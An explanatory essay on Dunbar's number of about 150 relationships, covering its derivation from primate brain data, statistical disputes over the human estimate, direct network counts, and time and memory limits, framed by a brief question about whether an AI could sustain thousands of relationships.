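# Dunbar's number, and whether an AI could keep thousands of relationships at once

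## What is Dunbar's number and how was it calculated?

Dunbar's number is a proposed limit, of about 150, on the stable relationships one person can maintain. Robin Dunbar, a British anthropologist, calculated it in the early 1990s from data on the brains and group sizes of monkeys and apes. Dunbar (2025), in *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, counts a relationship among the 150 if it is mutual, has a history, and involves trust and some obligation to help. This excludes acquaintances and familiar faces. If something like this limit holds, it also caps the coalition one person can build through personal ties. A coalition here is a group of people who will act together, at some sacrifice to themselves, for a shared aim or leader. An AI model may not have the same cap, because its developer can run many instances (copies of the model) at once and give them persistent memory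 (records of past conversations that they can use in later ones). Whether such a system could keep thousands of relationships going, and whether that would give it any power, depends partly on what produces the limit in people.

Dunbar settled on the number before he settled on that definition. In *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, Dunbar (1993) applied the primate figures to people for the first time, and wrote more loosely of relationships that an individual maintains by personal contact. In *The functions of grooming and language*, a commentary in the same journal issue, Hauser, Gardner and colleagues (1993) complained that he never defined "relationship". They pointed out that some relationships take more effort than others. Kinship and loyalty probably make a tie easy to keep up, while a tie between a boss and an employee takes more work, so someone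 with 200 mostly easy ties might still have room for more.

### The social brain hypothesis

A human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a large brain must have a benefit that outweighs its energy use. Many biologists thought the benefit was in getting food, because primates have to find scattered ripe fruit, remember the layout of a large range, and extract termites from mounds. The social brain hypothesis instead proposes that primates evolved large brains to manage relationships, so brain size limits group size.

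Dunbar (1992), in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, tested the two views against each other. He looked at the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up 50% to 80% of a primate's brain and does much of its reasoning. Species with a relatively larger neocortex lived in larger groups, but neocortex size was not correlated with the ecological measures, such as the share of fruit in the diet or the size of the home range. Dunbar conceded in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998) that group size is a rough measure of how complicated an animal's social life is, but field researchers had counted groups in many species and had little other data he could compare.

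Dunbar proposed that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much social information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can monitor at once. When a group outgrows that number, it becomes unstable and starts to break up. In his later work, he attributes much of the processing load to mentalising, which means working out what another person thinks, wants or believes about others. In *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, Dunbar (2020) reports that people who are better at mentalising have more friends.

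Over evolutionary time, a habitat that calls for large groups favours larger brains, though biologists still dispute whether social life or diet contributed more to brain growth. Within one animal's lifetime, however, brain size is fixed and limits group size. This is why Dunbar thought he could predict group size from brain size.

### From a brain ratio to 148 people

For the human estimate he used the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Of the brain measures he tried it fitted best, accounting for 76% of the variation in average group size across 36 primate genera (a genus is a set of closely related species). The line through those 36 points is:

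log(N) = 0.093 + 3.389 log(CR)

N is the average group size, CR is the neocortex ratio, and the logarithms are to base 10. Without logarithms, the equation is N ≈ 1.24 × CR^3.389.

The human brain in Dunbar's data has a volume of 1251.8 cubic centimetres, of which the neocortex takes up 1006.5. Dividing that by the remaining 245.3 gives a neocortex ratio of 4.1. The base-10 logarithm of 4.1 is 0.6128. Multiplying by 3.389 gives 2.0768, adding 0.093 gives 2.1698, and 10 to that power is 147.8, which people now round to 150. Because this calculation in effect raises the ratio to the power of 3.389, a ratio 10% higher would give a group almost 40% larger.

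The human neocortex ratio is also well above the range of the data used to fit the line. The highest ratio among the other apes in the 1993 paper is 3.2, for chimpanzees. Dunbar acknowledged there that extrapolating beyond the data "is frowned on", but defended it because his work was exploratory and not yet explanatory. The 95% confidence limits on his estimate are 100.2 and 231.1. Other brain measures give different estimates. Neocortex volume relative to body weight gives 107.6, an index of surplus neurons gives 189.1, and neocortex volume alone gives 248.6, which is outside the confidence limits.

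The choice of group sizes also affects the result. Dunbar used averages, arguing that a primate group grows until it can divide into two viable ones, so the largest groups on record are already close to collapse. Hauser and colleagues replied that gorilla and howler monkey groups instead change size as individuals come and go, and that the maximum would be a better guide to a cognitive ceiling. Their more damaging objection was about the prosimians (lemurs, bushbabies and their relatives), which sit at the small-brained end of the graph, farthest from humans. Dunbar had counted the prosimians that forage together. Counting those that sleep together gives a predicted human group of 71.5, or 58 without log-transforming the data. This defensible change cuts Dunbar's number by half or more, and researchers still argue over whether the regression can support any single figure.

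### Grooming, time and language

A brain that can follow 148 relationships is of little use without the time to keep them up. Monkeys and apes do this by grooming, picking through one another's fur, sometimes for hours a day. Dunbar took 22 species of Old World monkeys and apes that live in stable groups and fitted a second line:

G = −0.772 + 0.287N

G is the percentage of the day an animal spends grooming, and it rises by roughly 0.29 percentage points with each additional group member. Group size accounts for 59% of the variation in grooming time, a looser fit than for the brain data. For a group of 147.8, the equation gives 42% of the day, with a range of 28% to 66% across the confidence limits on group size. The highest figure in the data was 18.9%, for a group of baboons, and Dunbar took about 20% to be the most that primates can spend grooming, since they also have to find food. Setting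 G to 20 and solving for N gives a group of about 72, so by this estimate grooming alone could hold together a group only half the size predicted from the human brain.

Dunbar proposed that language evolved as a more efficient form of grooming, which let early humans hold larger groups together without spending half the day on it. Grooming occupies both animals completely and reaches one partner at a time. A person can talk while walking or gathering food, and to several people at once.

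He used this to predict the size of conversations. Chimpanzees live in groups averaging 53.5, and 147.8 divided by 53.5 is 2.76, so speech should reach about 2.8 listeners where grooming reaches one, and conversations should have at most about 3.8 people, including the speaker. Conversations counted in a university refectory averaged about 3.4 people. A count of 3,070 restaurant bookings in Massachusetts averaged exactly 3.8, but this is weaker support than it looks, because parties of two and four were the most common and restaurants have their own reasons for tables of that size. The topics of the refectory conversations were at least consistent with the theory, since about 38% of the talk concerned personal relationships and another 24% personal experiences.

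Hauser and colleagues noted that none of this shows why language evolved, since people may now use it for purposes unrelated to its origin.

Grooming may build trust because it takes time, which makes interest in the other animal hard to fake. Talk takes little effort, so a listener has more trouble telling a committed friend from a cheat. The same doubt applies to any bond that one side can keep up with almost no effort.

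In *Brains, grouping and language*, another commentary from the same issue, Harcourt questioned whether the brain was the tighter constraint, since an animal might run out of time to maintain its relationships long before it lost track of them. He cited an experiment in which a researcher threw peanuts between pairs of macaques. In groups of up to about 300, far more than Dunbar's limit for any monkey, each animal seemed to know whether it could safely take the nut. Harcourt admitted that this is a simple kind of knowledge, and it is much simpler than knowing who will side with whom.

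### Grooming partners as allies

In Dunbar's account, primates groom each other to secure allies. Animals in a group harass one another, and each faces more harassment as the group grows. Small sets of regular grooming partners protect each other against this. Dunbar wrote in 1993 that the partners' willingness to help each other depends directly on how much time they spend grooming each other. They seldom have to fight, because the risk of facing several opponents at once mostly keeps other animals away.

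Monkeys in large groups spend more of their grooming on the same few partners instead of adding new ones, because they need those allies more, and this affects how to read the grooming equation. Hauser and colleagues argued against Dunbar that if a bigger group does not mean more relationships to maintain, it creates no need for a new and more efficient way of maintaining them. Dunbar's account offers a partial answer, which is that large groups are made up of small cliques joined together, so the strength of the cliques limits the size of the group. Kudo and Dunbar (2001), in *Neocortex size and social network size in primates*, found that species with larger grooming cliques also have a relatively larger neocortex and live in larger groups. This correlation fits the account but does not show that the cliques hold the group together.

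The human equivalent of a grooming clique, the people who would take a serious risk on someone's behalf, is therefore much smaller than 150. The wider circle can still matter in a fight. Dunbar noted that among New Guinea farming peoples, groups of roughly clan size supplied an outer network of people to call on during raids.

### The first human comparisons

Dunbar predicted a human group size of 150 before he looked for evidence of it. He recalled in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His ‘Number’ Still Counts* (2021) that the figure struck him as low, so he went to the library to look up the sizes of natural human groups. He reasoned that the human brain reached its present size about 250,000 years ago, so hunter-gatherers were the best available guide to the groups it evolved for. He also included small-scale farmers who clear and burn patches of forest, treating them as hunter-gatherers who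 had settled down.

Such people belong to several groups at once, and the primate data don't show which of these corresponds to a troop of monkeys. Dunbar therefore asked whether any kind of human group was consistently the predicted size. He found three size classes: overnight camps of 30 to 50 people, villages or clans of 100 to 200, and tribes of 500 to 2,500. His table lists 21 entries, but only nine have an average from a proper census for villages or clans.

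| People | Place | Average size of village or clan |
|---|---|---|
| Walbiri | Australia | 221.5 |
| Tauade | New Guinea | 202.5 |
| Ruhua Nualu | Indonesia | 180.0 |
| !Kung San | Botswana | 152.3 |
| Inuit | Canada | 150.0 |
| Various peoples | New Guinea | 128.7 |
| Kaluli | New Guinea | 109.1 |
| Yanomamo | Venezuela | 101.9 |
| Mae Enga | New Guinea | 90.0 |

The nine groups average 148.4, very close to the predicted 147.8, but the match is less impressive given the data behind it. Four of the nine come from New Guinea, and the individual figures range from 90 to more than 220. The Mae Enga figure is for sub-clans, and using the 350 given for full clans in a footnote to the table raises the average to 177.3. Including societies for which ethnographers gave only a range instead lowers it to 134.8. All these averages fall within the confidence limits of 100 to 231, but so would many other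 values. The better evidence is that the averages for camps and tribes, 37.7 and 1,154.7, fall clearly outside those limits.

Dunbar also cited the Hutterites, a Christian group who farm communally in North America. They split a colony when it reaches about 150 people, because beyond that size peer pressure no longer keeps members in line and they would rather divide than set up a police force. This illustrates the mechanism well but is awkward as a measurement, because 150 is the size at which colonies divide. Dunbar's own rule for monkeys was to compare average group sizes, and the 51 colonies in his source averaged 106.9 people.

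Dunbar also used armies as evidence. The company, the smallest unit that operates independently, averaged 179.6 soldiers across ten twentieth-century examples, from 124 in Britain in 1940 to 223 in the United States the same year. Dunbar argued that commanders want units as large as possible but suffer badly when units fail to coordinate, so centuries of trial and error should have pushed companies up to the human limit on group size. But a company also has officers, ranks and platoons, which may affect its size as much as the number of comrades a soldier can know.

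Dunbar acknowledged in 1998 that anyone can find groups to match a favourite number, writing, "It is easy, of course, to play the numerologist." But he argued that human groups cluster around a series of sizes (then given as 5, 12, 35, 150, 500 and 2,000), with hardly any overlap between them.

### The layers inside the 150

Later work turned that series into the network layers, which are nested circles of about 5, 15, 50 and 150 of a person's contacts, each less close than the last. The counts are cumulative, so the 15 include the 5, and the outermost circle adds only about 100 people to the 50 inside it. Zhou, Sornette and colleagues (2005), in *Discrete Hierarchical Organization of Social Group Sizes*, found that each layer is close to three times the size of the one within it. They call the innermost layer the support clique, the three to five people someone would turn to for advice or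 help in severe emotional or financial distress.

Sociologists distinguish a strong tie, a close relationship with frequent contact, from a weak tie, a distant one with little contact. The layers turn this distinction into a scale, which Dunbar attributes to how people divide their limited social time. He estimates that keeping a relationship in its layer requires contact at least once a week for the inner 5, once a month for the 15 and once a year for the 150. Outside the 150 he places about 500 acquaintances and 1,500 familiar faces, up to a limit of about 5,000 faces that a person can recognise. Dealings with these people are mostly transactional.

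The figure of 150 is an average, and the number varies considerably with age, gender, personality and circumstances (Dunbar, 2024, *The social brain hypothesis*). The people who make up the 150 also change over time. The inner 5 lose about one member a decade, but in the other layers up to 30% of a person's contacts move to a different layer or drop out in a single year. Family ties survive neglect fairly well. A friendship starts to weaken within a few months without contact, and after about three years even a once-close friend is likely to have dropped out of the 150.

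## Is there really a limit near 150?

The case for Dunbar's number combines three claims that can be wrong independently: that brain size predicts group size across primate species, that this pattern gives a reliable figure for humans, and that people's networks cluster near 150. People might well have about 150 relationships each even if the primate data were no guide to human group size.

### Brain size, group size and diet

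In 2024 Dunbar counted more than 50 published analyses of primates and wrote that brain size predicted group size in all but five. The tally overstates the independent evidence because, as Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind point out in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* (2021), most of these studies reuse the same brain measurements.

Diet is the main rival explanation for large brains. In 2017 DeCasien, Williams and Higham reported that diet, not sociality, predicted primate brain size. Dunbar and Shultz (2023), in *Four errors and a fallacy*, replied that this analysis tested the wrong hypothesis. A multiple regression allows only one outcome variable, and DeCasien and colleagues chose brain size, with diet and group size as possible causes. They were in effect asking what allows a species to grow a large brain, and food is an obvious answer because brains use so much energy. Dunbar's hypothesis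 is about what a brain of a given size allows a species to do, so group size should be the outcome. Dunbar and Shultz analysed one data set four times, using a different outcome each time (fruit in the diet, brain size, body size and group size), and got four different patterns of cause and effect.

They prefer path analysis, which compares whole networks of possible causes. In their analysis, neocortex size was linked to group size, while eating fruit was linked to the size of the rest of the brain. They are right that the choice of outcome matters. But they concede that primate brains and groups grew so closely together that nobody can tell which changed first. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* that both factors contribute, which seems the safest reading for now.

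The diet dispute matters less for the human number than it might seem. In *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, Dunbar argues that even if primates grew large brains for some unrelated reason, brain size could still limit the groups they can hold together today. That reply works, but the human number then depends entirely on the correlation between brain size and group size. Lindenfors and Lind wrote in The Conversation that this correlation can disappear once a model includes other facts about how the animals live.

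### Reading a human figure off the line

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind repeated Dunbar's extrapolation with newer methods and more species, using neocortex volumes for 71 species and brain and body weights for 142. Both methods account for the resemblance between related species, so ten kinds of macaque do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Generalised least squares finds the best-fitting line, while Bayesian modelling calculates how probable each possible line is, given the data.

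The Bayesian models predicted an average human group of between 69 and 109 people, and generalised least squares predicted between 16 and 42. The 95% intervals ranged from 4 to 520 for the Bayesian models and from 2 to 336 for generalised least squares. Lindenfors and colleagues thought the fairest test of Dunbar's hypothesis was a Bayesian model with the neocortex and the rest of the brain as separate predictors. It gave 69.2, with an interval of 3.8 to 292. One version in their appendix gave 134, fairly close to 150, but its interval ran from 7 to 583. They concluded that naming any single figure is futile.

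The regression uses average group sizes, so all these figures, like Dunbar's original 147.8, are averages rather than maximums. Lindenfors and colleagues suggest using the upper end of the interval to estimate a maximum from this kind of analysis. That upper end is above 150 in seven of their eight main models. Even so, it is only a rough guide, because poor data also widen the interval without changing the actual limit.

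Dunbar first replied, in The Conversation in 2021, that the Stockholm group had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary least squares minimises the vertical distances between the points and the line, which here are errors in group size, and assumes that the brain measurements are exact. When they aren't, the line is too flat and predicts too small a group for humans, who are at the far right of the graph. Reduced major axis regression allows for error on both axes. Its slope is the least squares slope divided by the correlation coefficient, so it is steeper whenever the points do not lie exactly on a line. By Dunbar's account, least squares predicts a human group of 71 and reduced major axis regression predicts 158 from the same data.

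Dunbar is right about the direction of the bias, but the size of the correction is harder to defend. This method steepens the line more when the data are noisier, whether the noise comes from badly measured brains or from real differences between species with similar brains. Lindenfors and Lind call this a severe over-correction. When they tried the method, it predicted a human group size of 289.8 (interval 226 to 372), or 404.1 (301 to 543) using only data from monkeys and apes. Neither interval includes 150. Dunbar himself got 158 with the method in 2021, 139 in the paper with Shultz, and 132 in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*.

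Dunbar also argues that primates follow several lines, which he and Shultz use to sort them into four "grades", sets of species whose lines sit one above another. A single line through all the points is flatter than the lines within the grades. This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooling sets of data hides or reverses the trend within each. With grades allowed for, the neocortex ratio explains 98% of the variation in group size, up from 73%. On this view, humans belong in the same grade as the apes, and the line for that grade predicts a human group of 152.2.

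This recovers the number, but the ape data cover only four genera (gibbons, gorillas, orang-utans and chimpanzees), and four points can lie close to a line by luck. Dunbar describes the grade as including "all the apes and humans". If the human point was used to fit the line, the line's prediction of the human figure is circular. A separate line for apes alone gives 139.8. The original 147.8 came from 36 genera, so the old and new figures agree but were reached by different methods.

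With so few points, each decision about the data matters. Dunbar's recent manuscript, *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, counts orang-utans by the community that shares an area, although they mostly live alone. He enters the chimpanzee genus twice, at 32 and 59, because its communities cluster around those two sizes. He also uses a somewhat different measure of the neocortex. With this measure, the apes no longer share a grade, and chimpanzees are in the top one while gorillas and gibbons are lower. He forms the grades by grouping species according to their distance from the overall line, which partly guarantees a good fit within each grade. Lindenfors and Lind object that the grades disregard evolutionary relationships. Dunbar answers that the grades reflect how species live together, and he would not expect them to follow ancestry.

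The two sides also disagree about which interval to use. Dunbar and Shultz say the Stockholm group should have given the uncertainty in the average, which on Dunbar's all-primate data runs from 55 to 120, rather than the wider spread of individual cases, from 26 to 251. (They call the narrow range a prediction interval and the wide one a confidence interval, which reverses the usual names.) They are wrong, because each point on the graph is already an average for one kind of primate, and predicting where a new point such as humans will fall requires the wider range, which accounts for how much the points scatter around the line. Dunbar and Shultz have a stronger objection to the lowest estimates. A human average of 16 would be smaller than the actual average for a third of other primate species, which is hard to believe.

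| Analysis | Primates used | Predicted human average |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar's original calculation | 36 genera | 147.8 |
| Bayesian, Lindenfors and colleagues | 71 to 142 species | 69 to 109 |
| Generalised least squares, Lindenfors and colleagues | 71 to 142 species | 16 to 42 |
| Ordinary least squares, Dunbar and Shultz | All in Dunbar's data | 82.4 |
| Reduced major axis, Dunbar and Shultz | All in Dunbar's data | 139.0 |
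| Least squares within the ape grade, Dunbar and Shultz | Apes, possibly with humans | 152.2 |
| Least squares, Dunbar and Shultz | Apes only | 139.8 |
| Reduced major axis, Stockholm group in The Conversation | All primates | 289.8 |
| Reduced major axis, Stockholm group in The Conversation | Monkeys and apes | 404.1 |

Dunbar's replies show that an average of 150 is compatible with the primate data, but not that the data predict it, since defensible methods give estimates from 16 to 404.

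### Counting relationships directly

Dunbar has stronger evidence from counts of people's actual networks. His best-known evidence comes from Christmas cards. In *Social Network Size in Humans*, Hill and Dunbar (2003) reasoned that British people try once a year to contact everyone whose relationship they value, so they asked 43 households to record who was getting a card. The households sent an average of 68 cards, and the average network was 153.5 people, counting everyone living at the addresses. For 22 of the households, Hill and Dunbar could also count only the people the senders meant to contact, which gave an average of 124.9.

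The average of 153.5 people, though close to 150, therefore includes some the sender may barely know, such as a friend's children. It is also an average per household, since couples usually send cards together, and one person's own network could be smaller. The households varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 84.5 people.

Phone records do not depend on what people choose to report. In a 2020 review, Dunbar lists average calling networks of 134.3 people for 26,680 mobile users in Europe and 141.4 for 15,209 in China. The averages are close, but call logs can include people the user barely knows, such as a plumber, and miss people the user sees in person, such as a neighbour.

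On Twitter, the estimated limit depends on what researchers count. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Gonçalves and colleagues analysed six months of conversations by 1.7 million users and put the maximum at 100 to 200 stable relationships. Users with more friends sent more replies to each friend up to about 80 friends, and beyond that each friend received fewer. This tests for a limit more directly than an average does, because it shows where attention per friend starts to fall. A replication on a random sample, *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies*, put the peak at about 87 friends. The number of friends whom users mentioned by name levelled off at 35 to 40 in an earlier study and at 71 in the replication.

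The closest match to 150 comes from Facebook, though it may also be the least informative. Dunbar cites a study of 61 million users who averaged 149 friends. But a Facebook friendship requires only that one person once accepted another's request. When researchers counted the people with whom users exchanged posts, networks averaged about 41 people in one data set and 27 in another. Dunbar treats these as the inner layers of larger networks and leaves them out of his average for the outermost layer. This is reasonable, since people also keep in touch in other ways, but it lets him treat an average near 150 as support for the theory without treating a much lower one as evidence against it.

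Researchers who try to count everyone a person knows get larger figures. They ask how many people someone knows in groups of known size. One such question, from *The Network Survival Method for Estimating Adult Mortality*, is "How many policemen do you know?" Someone who knows three people from groups that make up 1% of the population probably knows about 300 people in all. McCarty, Killworth and colleagues used this method on a national sample in the United States in *Comparing two methods for estimating network size* (2001). They also asked how many people respondents knew in categories such as family and co-workers. Both methods gave an average of about 291. The median usually quoted from this line of research is 231, which is lower than the mean because a few people know very many others.

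McCarty and colleagues also surveyed clergy, whom they expected to have large networks, and got a higher average. This suggests that the method detects real differences, although they did not settle how accurate it is. *Size estimation of key populations and ‘bridge populations’* (2024) reports a Ukrainian survey in which the average network size was 206 or 239, depending on which groups the researchers used, and individual estimates ran from 0 to 1,261. Hill and Dunbar acknowledge that earlier estimates of total networks range from about 250 to 5,000 people, depending on the definition.

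Dunbar responds that the larger counts include acquaintances. This probably explains much of the gap, but he does not apply the distinction consistently. His 2020 list includes Facebook friends and email networks averaging 250 people, but leaves out the American figure of 291.

Frequency of contact does not distinguish the two kinds of count either. An Iranian study, *Estimating the prevalence alcohol use disorder and relapse risks in Kermanshah Province*, used a figure of 308 people known to each adult, counting only those whom respondents knew by name and face, could easily reach, and had been in touch with in the past year. Dunbar's threshold for the 150 is also contact once a year. The difference must therefore lie in trust and obligation, which call logs and friend lists do not record.

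Newer work on the layers has not settled the question, because researchers build the layer sizes into their methods. Li and colleagues asked 906 people how they divided their energy among their closest 5, the next circle out to 15 and the rest of the 150. The answers varied widely, but the researchers had first explained Dunbar's number to them and set the size of each circle. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (2026) looked for layers in an archive with unusually heavy traffic. Dunbar's usual contact frequencies obscured the layers, but a clearer structure appeared after the researchers rescaled those frequencies to fit the archive and kept his circle sizes. This supports the idea that people rank their contacts, but it is weak evidence for any particular total.

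### Culture and the size of groups

Dunbar's other evidence is the size of communities such as villages and clans. In *Dunbar's Number* (2011), the anthropologists Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon object that brain physiology alone cannot explain how people form and manage groups. They argue that people also use cultural tools, such as kinship terms, to keep track of one another. Someone can learn from a word such as "cousin" roughly how to treat a relative they have hardly met, without following that relative's history and alliances.

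Dunbar replies that critics who appeal to culture usually confuse close relationships with acquaintances. He has a point, because knowing how to treat a distant cousin is not the same as having a personal bond with one. Kinship terms may enlarge the group without enlarging anyone's personal network. But this also weakens his own evidence, because if kinship terms help hold a village or clan together, its size does not measure how many relationships each member can maintain.

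People who apply Dunbar's number often confuse a community with a personal network. According to Lindenfors and colleagues, the Swedish tax authority reorganised its offices to stay within 150 people, but colleagues would then fill each employee's limit and leave no room for family or friends. In Dunbar's version of the story, each tax officer was to deal with only 150 clients, few enough to know personally, which would leave no room for family or friends either.

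### What remains without the exact number

A looser claim, that people maintain at most hundreds of relationships, has better support. Counts that require regular exchanges on one platform tend to give a few dozen people, counts based on cards and phone calls give roughly 120 to 155, and surveys of everyone a person knows often give 200 to 300. Totals in the thousands include many people the respondent has no real relationship with. Even the Stockholm group's wide intervals stop in the hundreds. *Social Physics* (2026), a survey of research on social behaviour, treats the exact layer sizes as open to debate but treats as robust the finding that relationships compete for scarce time, attention and brain capacity.

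The best evidence that this competition limits networks comes from comparing people with larger and smaller ones. Roberts et al. (2009) found a distinct upper bound on the total size of the networks they studied, which an average alone would not show. They also found that people with larger networks felt less close, on average, to both the relatives and the friends in them. Someone who adds another hundred contacts may therefore have to accept weaker ties with many of them.

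## What sets the limit: memory, time or attention?

This trade-off between the number of ties and their closeness suggests that every relationship uses a limited resource. That resource could be memory for who people are, time to spend with them, or the attention needed to follow what they think and want. The distinction matters because an AI might escape one of these limits but not another.

### Faces, names and who gets on with whom

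Face memory is unlikely to limit people to 150 relationships, because they know thousands of faces. *How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) puts the average at about 5,000. Its 25 participants, students at two Scottish universities, each spent an hour listing people they knew personally whose faces they could picture or expected to recognise. A description such as "school janitor" was enough. They spent a separate hour listing famous people. They had slowed down but were still adding entries when each hour ended, so the researchers extended the trend to estimate how many faces they would have listed before running out. The estimate was 549 personally known faces and 395 famous ones, or 944 in all.

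People also recognise many faces they fail to recall. To allow for this, the researchers showed participants two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures and counted a face as known only if the participant recognised both. Participants recognised 4.62 of these figures for every one they had listed from memory. The researchers scaled up the totals in roughly this proportion and got an average of 4,240 faces, which they rounded up to 5,000. Every participant's estimate fell between 1,000 and 10,000.

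That total includes actors and politicians. Applying the same ratio to the personally known faces alone gives about 2,500, or some 17 times Dunbar's number, although the ratio may be different for people one has actually met. The study counted the faces people already know, and they might be able to learn many more. For a few people, though, face memory may be the tighter limit. In *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, a survey of people with lifelong face blindness, the median respondent could reliably recognise only seven people out of context.

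To keep up a relationship, people have to remember more than a face or a name. They also need to remember a shared history, what they owe each other and, in a group, who gets on with whom. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 11,175 pairs among 150 people and 49,995,000 among 10,000. The larger group has about 67 times as many people but almost 4,500 times as many pairs.

A person doesn't have to store every pair of people separately. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* (Thompson and Parkinson, 2024) describes evidence that the brain stores social knowledge more compactly, in some of the same regions it uses for navigation. In one experiment it reviews, volunteers learned how competent and how popular each member of a group was. When they later compared possible collaborators, their brain activity had a grid-like pattern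 similar to the one for locations in physical space. A mental map with two such scales needs only 300 values to place 150 people.

Friendships may suit a different format, a graph that records only the ties that exist. If everyone has 20 friends within the group, there are 1,500 ties among 150 people and 100,000 among 10,000, so the number of ties grows in proportion to the number of people rather than its square. This research is about how the brain stores social knowledge, not how much it can hold, so it gives no limit to compare with the 5,000 faces. Friendships and quarrels also change, and keeping up with them takes time.

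### The hours a friendship takes

Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, asked 355 adults who had recently moved about someone they had met since, and followed 112 new students through their first weeks at university. From both studies, he estimated that two people need 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends and more than 200 to become close friends, the University of Kansas reported in *How to make friends?* (2018).

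The combined figures hide a large difference between adults and students. Simply Psychology's *How many hours does it take to make a friend?* lists 94, 164 and 219 hours for the adults but only 43, 57 and 119 for the students. The adults estimated from memory and may have counted hours from after the friendship had formed, which would make their figures too high. Hall studied only acquaintances that lasted, so his figures leave out time spent on those that didn't last. In *Homophily in friendship choice during an early life transition*, Kempnich, Wölfer and Hewstone stress how quickly friendships form among strangers, though they agree that meaningful ones take time.

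What people do together matters as well as how much time they spend. Hours spent working or attending classes together were linked to lower closeness. Among the students, small talk about sport or television was also linked to lower closeness, while joking, catching up and serious conversation were linked to growing closeness.

Even the lower estimates are large compared with the time people have for socialising. Simply Psychology quotes a figure of 41 minutes a day for the average person, or about 250 hours a year. At that rate, one new close friend would take up most of a year's socialising time, though the figure probably leaves out a good deal of talk at work and over meals.

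Existing friendships need time too. *Managing Relationship Decay* followed 25 students for 18 months as they left school for university or work. They came to feel less close to friends in both the inner and outer layers, but closer to their relatives. Dunbar reports that after an unusually long gap between phone calls, the next call lasts about 50% longer, perhaps because people are trying to make up for neglect.

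*Beyond Dunbar circles* (Tamarit, Sánchez and Cuesta, 2022) gives the usual division of social time as about 40% for the closest five people, 20% for the next ten and 40% for everyone else. The last column below applies these shares to 250 hours a year.

| Part of the network | People | Share of social time | Share for each person | Time for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 5 | 40% | 8% | 20 hours a year |
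| Next closest | 10 | 20% | 2% | 5 hours a year |
| Rest of the 150 | 135 | 40% | 0.3% | 44 minutes a year |

If someone divided the same 250 hours equally among 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows, each would get three minutes a year. Time therefore limits how many relationships a person can keep long before memory for faces does.

People think they divide their energy even more unevenly. Participants in the survey by Li and colleagues estimated that they gave 58% of their energy, which includes effort as well as time, to their closest five people, 25% to the next ten and 17% to the rest. That works out at 11.6% per person in the first group, 2.5% in the second and 0.12% in the third.

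### New friends, same pattern

If people have only so much contact to give, a new friend should displace an old one. Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012), in *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, looked for this in the phone records of 24 British school leavers over 18 months. Each participant received a phone with 500 free minutes a month, so price did little to limit their calls. They tended to feel closer to the people they called more often.

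The researchers split the records into three six-month periods. For each participant, they ranked the people called and calculated the share of calls that went to each rank. They named this pattern a social signature. Women made 25% of their calls to their top contact and 48% to their top three, compared with 20% and 40% for men.

Most participants left for university after the first period, and 41% of their top 20 contacts in the second period were new. Yet each participant's signature stayed much the same. The researchers compared signatures using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.036 between one person's signatures in consecutive periods and 0.086 between the signatures of different people. Participants whose top contact changed tended to give the new one a similar share of calls.

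The pattern seen in the 24 teenagers also appears in other groups. Heydari, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Multichannel social signatures and persistent features of ego networks*, found it in the calls and texts of 506,330 mobile users, even though many users called one set of people and texted another. *Communication Now and Then* (2021) found persistent signatures in historical letters, and *Long-term evolution of email networks* (2015) found them in email over three years. But most of the email users spread their messages fairly evenly, so people keep to a pattern more reliably than they favour a few contacts.

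A stable signature is weaker evidence for a limit than it may seem, because someone with unlimited time could also have one out of habit. Shares always add up to 100%, so evidence for a ceiling has to come from totals. Miritello, Lara and colleagues (2013), in *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction*, found that each person has a finite communication capacity, which limits how many ties they can keep active at once. Some people use this capacity to keep the same ties for a long time, while others keep dropping ties and starting new ones.

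### How a fixed budget produces layers

Tamarit, Cuesta and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive resource allocation determines the organization of personal networks*, showed that limited cognitive resources could also explain why networks have layers. For example, a tie in the innermost layer might take 4 units of these resources to maintain, and ties in the next three layers might take 3, 2 and 1. Someone with 5, 10, 35 and 100 people in the four layers, or 150 in all, would use 20 + 30 + 70 + 100 = 220 units.

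The model starts from the total budget, S, and the number of ties, L, and works out how the ties are likely to fall into layers. Many arrangements would use up the same budget. The researchers chose among them by maximum entropy, a standard method that builds in the known constraints and assumes as little as possible beyond them. In effect it favours arrangements that can come about in many different ways. If the cost drops by one unit from each layer to the next, the result is:

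(expected ties in the next layer out) / (expected ties in this layer) = e^μ

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For a given set of costs, μ depends only on S/L, the average budget per tie.

When people have many ties and few resources for each, μ is positive and every layer is larger than the one inside it. If e^μ is 3, for example, 150 ties fall into layers of about 4, 11, 34 and 101. Dunbar counts layers cumulatively, which gives circles of about 4, 15, 49 and 150.

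When people have few ties and ample resources for each, μ is negative and the pattern reverses, so most of their ties are close. This could happen on a ship or in a small village, where there are few people to befriend. Someone with 220 units of resources could maintain at most 220 ties if each took the minimum of 1 unit, or 55 if each took the maximum of 4. The pattern reverses below 88 ties, when the average available for each tie rises above 2.5 units, halfway between the minimum and the maximum.

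These thresholds match the ones in the paper, but they depend on how many units each kind of tie is assumed to take. If the four kinds take 5, 4, 3 and 2 units instead, the same calculation gives a maximum of 185 ties and a reversal at about 106, so the model is not independent evidence for any particular limit. The assumed units also don't look much like hours. By the time shares above, each of the closest five people gets 27 times as much time as someone in the outer 135, whereas the model assumes four times as much. With steps as uneven as the time shares suggest, the model would no longer make each layer a constant multiple of the one inside it.

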